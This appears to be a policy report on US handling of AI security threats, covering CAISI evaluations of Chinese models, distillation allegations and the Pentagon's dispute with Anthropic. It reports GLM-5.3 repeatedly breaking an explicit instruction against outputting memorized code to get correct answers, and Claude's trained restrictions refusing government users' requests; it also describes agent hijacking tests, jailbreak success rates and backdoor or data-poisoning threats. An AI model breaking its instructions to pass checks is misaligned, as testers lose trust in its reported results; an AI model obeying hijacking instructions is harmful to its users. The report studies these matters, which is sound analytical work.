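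The proposed powers differed as well. After the chatbot hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The House committees wanted limits on which models the government and its contractors could use. Neither proposal would do much to find a backdoor in an American model. Another bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer because it would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. The tests would cover loss of control as well as use by foreign adversaries.

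Congress can therefore examine both foreign and domestic threats, and senators from both parties have proposed powers over domestic developers. But the chatbot hearings dealt mainly with harm to individual users, especially children. Members tend to discuss sabotage, cyberweapons and the most capable models in national security hearings, which usually treat the threat as foreign.

The select committee lapses unless each new House votes to keep it, and the next House takes office in January 2027. Members of both parties are concerned about Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda in Chinese models.

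### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. President Trump had already said the plan's purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Companies that wanted something from the plan therefore had good reason to explain how their requests would help the US beat China.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that OpenAI, in its submission, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI argued that state AI laws could burden companies and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon argued more mildly that technological dynamism and open markets best served national security. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to rapid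 deployment and more energy for data centers, and warned that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the bargain behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety rules to move faster, on the theory that they can impose rules later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the country's lead lasts, regulation substantially slows developers, and the extra speed improves security more than the missing rules damage it.

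Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability. On the third, he argues that deregulation would remove measures such as screening of DNA orders and evaluation of model risks, which would benefit adversaries.

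The companies could accept Abiri's figures and draw the opposite conclusion. OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and treated this as a reason for urgency. The joint House report cites an American developer's finding that, in September 2026, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lead is too short to support any plan to win first and regulate later, but defenders who use it well could fix many software flaws in that time.

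OpenAI and Google could also have argued for their proposal without mentioning China. A developer that serves the whole country could face dozens of different state laws on the same model, and federal agencies know more than a state legislature about weapons and foreign spies. Mentioning China adds urgency and makes opponents of the proposal look willing to lose to China.

OpenAI also cited competition with China to defend its use of copyrighted material against the claims of American authors and publishers, who posed no security threat. It told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on anything while American developers could not rely on fair use.

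Anthropic asked for federal agencies to be able to assess "any powerful AI system" quickly, which would include its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats. Companies can cite the same rival to argue for more testing or for fewer rules, so counting their mentions of China would not show which they are arguing for.

It is hard to tell how much the companies' submissions achieved. Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the companies filed them. The final plan, which the White House released in July as *Winning the Race*, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, which was close to what OpenAI and Google wanted. But in May the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes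 to 1. That vote counts against Abiri's description of the security argument against regulation as nearly irresistible.

Some of the companies' language reappeared in Congress. OpenAI's submission compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. Twenty months later, the two House committees opened their report with the Huawei comparison. They may have reached it independently, since Huawei is the obvious precedent, but they also consulted frontier AI developers, which sell the main alternatives to the Chinese models under investigation.

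### The distillation advisory

The government's and the companies' interests align most closely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a single busy customer, so the evidence of a campaign is the coordination between the accounts. The White House followed in April with a memo to agencies accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo mainly promised to share information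 and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming.

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on September 8. The agencies named six Chinese companies and gave much more detail, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that DeepSeek had drawn on four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Grok 4, and that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. They also said the companies spread their requests across accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

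The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. They judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in Chan Ho-him, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to CyberScoop, Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The agencies were thus accusing foreign developers as the main threat source, with a foreign state in a lesser role.

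China disputes both the facts and the description. Its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, since developers everywhere use distillation.

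That last point is partly right. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics commonly use the technique in research. The American agencies accept that the practice is common but object to fake accounts, evasion and scale. Moonshot, unlike Google, copied another company's models without permission, so the double standard is smaller than the ministry suggests. A better comparison is with the authors and media organizations suing American AI companies for training on their work without consent.

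Most of the numbers come from the companies that say they were copied, which hold the account records and benefit if the government acts. The numbers may still be accurate, and the agencies have endorsed the general accusation. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese developers can do.

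Just Security published an argument for involving intelligence and security agencies when customers break a company's terms of use. It holds that the government has its own interest, separate from the companies', in keeping advanced abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, which would matter to the public even if American companies lost no money. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, emphasized economic competition more. AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence professionals, quoted him urging companies to act against campaigns that threaten to close the gap with the United States.

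These motives are easy to confuse. The analyst Qian told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", lead Americans to see competition with China less as a matter of innovation and more as one of national security.

The advisory asks American companies to watch for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and to share information about suspects. CISA recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that a model trained on them learns less. This could work well against Moonshot. But if a company suspects the wrong customer, an academic or business in the United States will get deliberately worse answers, probably without knowing it.

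## What US evaluators are told to test and what they publish

Most of the evidence about distillation came from the companies that wanted the government to act on it. CAISI can provide more independent evidence about AI models, because its staff run the models themselves and publish some of the results. Their choice of which models to run and which results to publish depends partly on instructions that the government rewrote in 2025 and has added to since.

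### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The order defined the most worrying models by what they could do, regardless of their country of origin. It covered models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

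The institute was part of NIST and could not force anyone to cooperate. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June, he complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department assigned the new center several kinds of evaluation, which do not all apply to the same systems.

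| What CAISI should assess | Whose systems |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | "U.S. and adversary AI systems" |
| Capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | No nationality given; CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers |
| Adoption | "Foreign AI systems" |
| Security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, including backdoors and covert behavior | "Adversaries' AI systems" |

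American models therefore get capability tests. These tests measure how well a model does what the tester asks, so they are unlikely to set off the hidden trigger that would reveal a backdoor.

The last row also leaves out some foreign attacks. If Chinese officers poisoned an American company's training data, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the malign foreign influence would reach the customer through an American system.

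A practical argument for the restriction is that American courts and investigators can demand documents from an American developer, while testing may be the only way to learn what a Chinese developer has done. The restriction also doesn't prohibit CAISI from looking for backdoors in American models.

The three risks named in the new list are only examples, so CAISI could also test for loss of control. But the department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the list includes nothing like Biden's concern about models that evade human control.

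CAISI must also represent American interests abroad by opposing foreign regulation it considers burdensome and helping to ensure that the US dominates international AI standards. This gives it a motive not to embarrass American developers. But NIST has long combined measurement with help for industry, and having a motive does not mean CAISI has ever suppressed a result.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It also told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan did not include an instruction to publish the tests done with American developers. CAISI released its first report on a Chinese developer that September and described it as a response to the plan.

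### A classified benchmark and a bill on CAISI

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a separate, classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

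Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. But ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

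The order mostly describes danger as coming from outside. Trump wanted to protect American computer systems from external threats and American technology from theft by adversaries, and he told prosecutors to prioritize criminals who use AI to break into computers. The order describes American developers as partners, but it also gives the government a way to examine their most capable models before release. Concern about foreign hackers can lead to more scrutiny of domestic systems, because a hacker in any country might use an American model.

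The classified benchmark covers cyber capabilities, but the order has no comparable process for biological weapons, backdoors or loss of control. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not provide for public reports.

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. Without such a law, a future Commerce secretary could reshape the center by announcement, as Lutnick did. The June version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year. The center would still have no regulatory powers, and the law would expire after five years.

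The bill would mostly close the gap in the June 2025 task list. The center would evaluate systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries and look for "any potential security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" resulting from AI systems. This wording would cover a backdoor that an American executive ordered.

Publication would remain uneven. The director could publish any evaluation but would not have to. Information that a company gave the center would be exempt from public-records requests. The center could not release it without the company's consent, and no American government body could use it to regulate the company's related activity. These protections would cover an American developer that provided an unreleased model, but not a Chinese developer that had put its weights online, because it would have given the center nothing to keep confidential.

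These rules are clearly meant to encourage companies to take part, since the center would depend on volunteers and few companies would volunteer evidence that a regulator could use against them. But under them, the public would probably learn more about Chinese models than American ones, even if the center tested both equally thoroughly.

### Six assessments of Chinese models

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. That December, it published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI also covered GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), in a summary (CAISI, 2026) and in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Within a week, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) followed with a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

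CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, quotes the assessment's main finding, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The score in the table comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

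| Published | Model | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capabilities, cost, hijacking, safeguards, censorship, adoption | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey a hijacker; answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| Dec. 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capabilities, censorship, adoption | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
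| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities, cost | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, hijacking, safeguards | Overall level of a US model from 6 months earlier; cyber level of one from 4 months earlier |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Cyber capabilities | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the top US models |
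| Sept. 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities | About 9.8 points out of 16 for writing attack code |

(A jailbreak is a way of putting a request that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The DeepSeek figures for hijacking and jailbreaks are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three.)

To say how far one model is behind another, CAISI has to combine scores from tests of different difficulty. It uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

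p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI scales ability scores so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

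The eight-month figure comes from matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, an American model of about the same ability that came out eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks seems to explain much of this difference. CAISI used some benchmarks that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. It also committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

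Britain's AISI got similar results for cyber capabilities alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed frontier models.

### How the hijacking and censorship tests work

AI agents often read emails, calendars and documents while working for a user. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In the test CAISI described in the GLM-5.2 report, an agent works in a simulated office full of invented data. CAISI inserts an attack and records whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task.

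CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2. For each model it tested, it used practice cases to find the most effective attack, then used that attack in the scored test, much as a real attacker would. It also used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model.

In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details, all in simulation. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence about DeepSeek's intentions. An attacker from any country could exploit it, including against Chinese users.

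The DeepSeek report compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. Without this comparison, readers could not tell whether DeepSeek's failures were unusual or typical of AI agents at the time.

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under somewhat different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, but used the American models through cloud services and, for the security and safeguard tests, with the protections that ordinary customers get. CAISI warned that tests through Zhipu's own service might give different results. Its method suits an American company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but is less suitable for judging which developer takes more care over its own service.

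CAISI tests for censorship by asking a model a set of questions and comparing its answers with a list of Communist Party talking points. The score is the average share of those points that the answers agree with. When questioned in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also put the questions to GPT-5, which provides a useful baseline because a model might repeat a talking point without anyone having trained it to.

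The test's list contains only Chinese talking points, so an American model trained to favor its developer or a political party in Washington could still get an excellent score. The test can support a claim about Chinese propaganda, but it can't establish that American models are free of political manipulation.

### What the results show about danger

Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from the DeepSeek report than its evidence supported. He said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested only one foreign developer.

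CAISI's later findings were more mixed. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It resisted new attacks better than the other open-weight models tested, though not as well as the closed American ones. If CAISI were selecting results to discredit Chinese models, it would probably have left out the later ones.

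CAISI mostly presents capability scores as a measure of who is ahead. Cybersecurity scores also measure how much damage a model could help someone do. ExploitBench tests how well models write code that exploits known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The Kimi K3 test had a similar result. The most capable models wrote code that could take over the target in an average of 20 out of 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected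 company.

By this measure, the most dangerous models in CAISI's tables were American. There is still good reason to worry about weaker Chinese models with open weights. Anthropic can choose who uses Mythos Preview, block suspicious requests and cut off an abusive customer, but nobody can impose these controls on a criminal who has downloaded GLM-5.2. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would pose the same danger.

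CAISI's reports also do not follow its instructions closely. The White House specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese censorship, but the three reports from May to July 2026 have no censorship score, and the GLM-5.3 assessment was about cyber capabilities. This is consistent with the halt that Representative Khanna asked about in August. The task list also emphasizes backdoors in adversaries' systems, but none of the main findings in the table concerns one. CAISI may have looked and found none, kept its findings secret, or postponed a test that is technically very hard.

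### What is known about tests of American models

The AI Safety Institute did publish reports on individual American models. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release for biological, cyber and software-development capabilities. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The American institute also found that well-known jailbreaks routinely got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards. CAISI later made much the same criticism of DeepSeek.

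All six assessments in the table are about Chinese models and include scores for named American models only as a comparison. The table may not include everything CAISI has published, and CAISI has drawn some attention to faults in American products. In September 2025 it publicized its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies described the results.

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with a hijacking attack and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards because CAISI and UK AISI had found ways around them.

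These accounts are good evidence that CAISI tests American models and that the tests can make products safer. They are weaker evidence about how safe the models are overall, because a company has little reason to publicize a fault it has not fixed. The reports on Chinese models have the opposite bias, because CAISI can publish a fault in a DeepSeek model without asking DeepSeek, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

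The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports also suggest that CAISI tests American models privately. For both reports, CAISI ran American closed models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers presumably gave CAISI special access. The lack of published reports on American models therefore doesn't mean that CAISI ignores them.

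Without public reports, legislators may never hear about a serious fault that CAISI finds in an American model if the company disputes how serious it is. Voluntary agreements make this more likely, because a company that dislikes publicity can stop cooperating.

But confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 reports came out under voluntary agreements with the same two companies, which evidently accepted publication. Something else has changed since then, perhaps the government's priorities, the companies' willingness to allow publication or the sensitivity of the results. The Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models suggests that priorities changed. The results may also have become more sensitive as American models' cyber capabilities grew, since a detailed report on what Mythos Preview can attack might help attackers.

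### Four assessments of GLM-5.3

Several organizations tested GLM-5.3 within about six weeks of one another, so the questions they asked can be compared. Zhipu itself had raised concerns about the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Zhipu announced the model on August 14, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Zhipu had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments.

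CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute measured how well GLM-5.3 writes attack code. Anthropic tested how easily someone could get past the model's safeguards. The security firm Irregular tested whether the model could carry out long attacks and whether it obeyed instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

| Assessor | Question | Main result |
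|---|---|---|
| CAISI | How capable is the model at cyberattacks? | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | How far does it get in attacking 41 known flaws? | Reached the most advanced level on 8, against none for GLM-5.2 |
| Anthropic | How easily can users bypass its safeguards? | Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time |
| Irregular | Can it complete long attacks, and does it follow rules? | Completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once; repeatedly broke an explicit rule |

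An evaluator who trusted the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 would have told the public that the model was almost harmless. It scored only 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the older GLM-5.2. The institute then found in its records that the model had never submitted any code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. As 日本時事新聞 reported, the institute changed three settings that control how the model's reasoning carries over from one step to the next. The score rose to 8.34, well above the 5.22 it recorded for Opus 4.8.

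CAISI's score of about 9.8 was higher partly because it gave the model three tries at each task and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute mostly gave it one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reaching some stage of an attack on a single try. If the tries are independent, its chance of reaching that stage at least once in three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Allowing three tries is probably more realistic, since an attacker can keep going. Zhipu also combined three runs and got about 8.7, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

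The Japanese institute put the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at about $679, which a small criminal group could easily afford. It also warned against reading too much into the scores, because the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training, and because the test left out the other protections that a real browser has. The institute suggested using such results to help security teams decide which flaws to fix first, a use that does not depend on where the model comes from.

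Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. They reported that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, a comparison that favors their employer but may well be accurate. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which makes the comparison less important. The researchers acknowledged that the model's abilities could also help defenders.

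In Irregular's tests of obedience, the threat comes from the AI system itself. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. A tester who checked only the answers would have missed this. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code, but in tests that didn't forbid it.

The other three assessors mainly measured how useful GLM-5.3 would be to an attacker, whether foreign or American. An American company can't use any of these results to determine whether Zhipu or the Chinese government has hidden a backdoor in the model, the danger the Commerce Department specifically told CAISI to look for in Chinese systems.

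## When powers built for foreign adversaries are used on domestic AI companies

In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official warned that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, might contain backdoors. US intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the warning arose from a contract dispute. Three months later the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in case foreign spies used them. In both cases the government acted against a domestic developer with powers that Congress had created mainly for foreign threats.

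### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that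 other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the military.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

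Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized such a broad ban on contractors. The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on two narrower laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
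| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
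| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the 2018 law as a shield against malicious foreign cyber espionage. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that agencies have rarely used the 2018 law.

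The government ordinarily gives a contractor it wants to bar notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 requires neither. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the California ruling that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due-process rights. Congress relied on internal checks instead. The secretary must find in writing that milder measures would not work and tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

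None of these checks worked as intended in Anthropic's case. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. One obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### Conduct, model behavior and trust

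In his four-page memo, Michael made the technical argument that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might hide biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's conduct, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, again when it became hostile in the press, and further when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

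The technical argument weakened in court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned" before delivery. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and any supplier could in principle poison a model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic.

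It is reasonable to assess whether a supplier can be trusted, including whether it has a motive to plant a backdoor, because tests can miss one. Lin objected that nobody had explained why a company that argued openly about contract terms would turn to secret sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A customer can want a product and dislike its conditions, but it is harder to see why the Pentagon would want a product from a supplier it really suspected of sabotage.

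Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied section 3252, which is aimed at covert acts. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. The majority gave more weight to how the model behaves. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had described what appear to be some of the same events more mildly. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic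 had worked promptly to fix the problem. As for the military operation, an executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

The judges also disagreed about intent. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. In a phrase that CCIA quotes, the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

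The 2018 law could fill part of the gap that Banerjee and Aarne found in the treatment of domestic backdoors. An agency could exclude a company whose management had secretly ordered a backdoor, because the law's phrase "any person" includes an American chief executive. Henderson's reading would allow this too, since a hidden backdoor is deceptive. The majority's reading would also let agencies exclude suppliers that state their restrictions openly.

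As of November 2026, the case was still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. The California ruling has had limited practical effect. The government was expected to appeal it, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Michael insisted afterwards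 that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

### The export-control order of June 12

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei an "is-informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export, without first publishing a rule for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

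Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The letter therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's citizenship.

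The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could use the model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Little public evidence supported this concern. Another company had claimed that it could jailbreak the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the company was apparently Amazon, and criticized the government for acting without formal testing or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

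The order restricted access by nationality, although an American can exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from accessing the model to fix its safeguards.

The department soon allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether, and the models returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it, so this evaluation also concerned access to the models. The word "now" suggests something had changed, perhaps Anthropic's safeguards.

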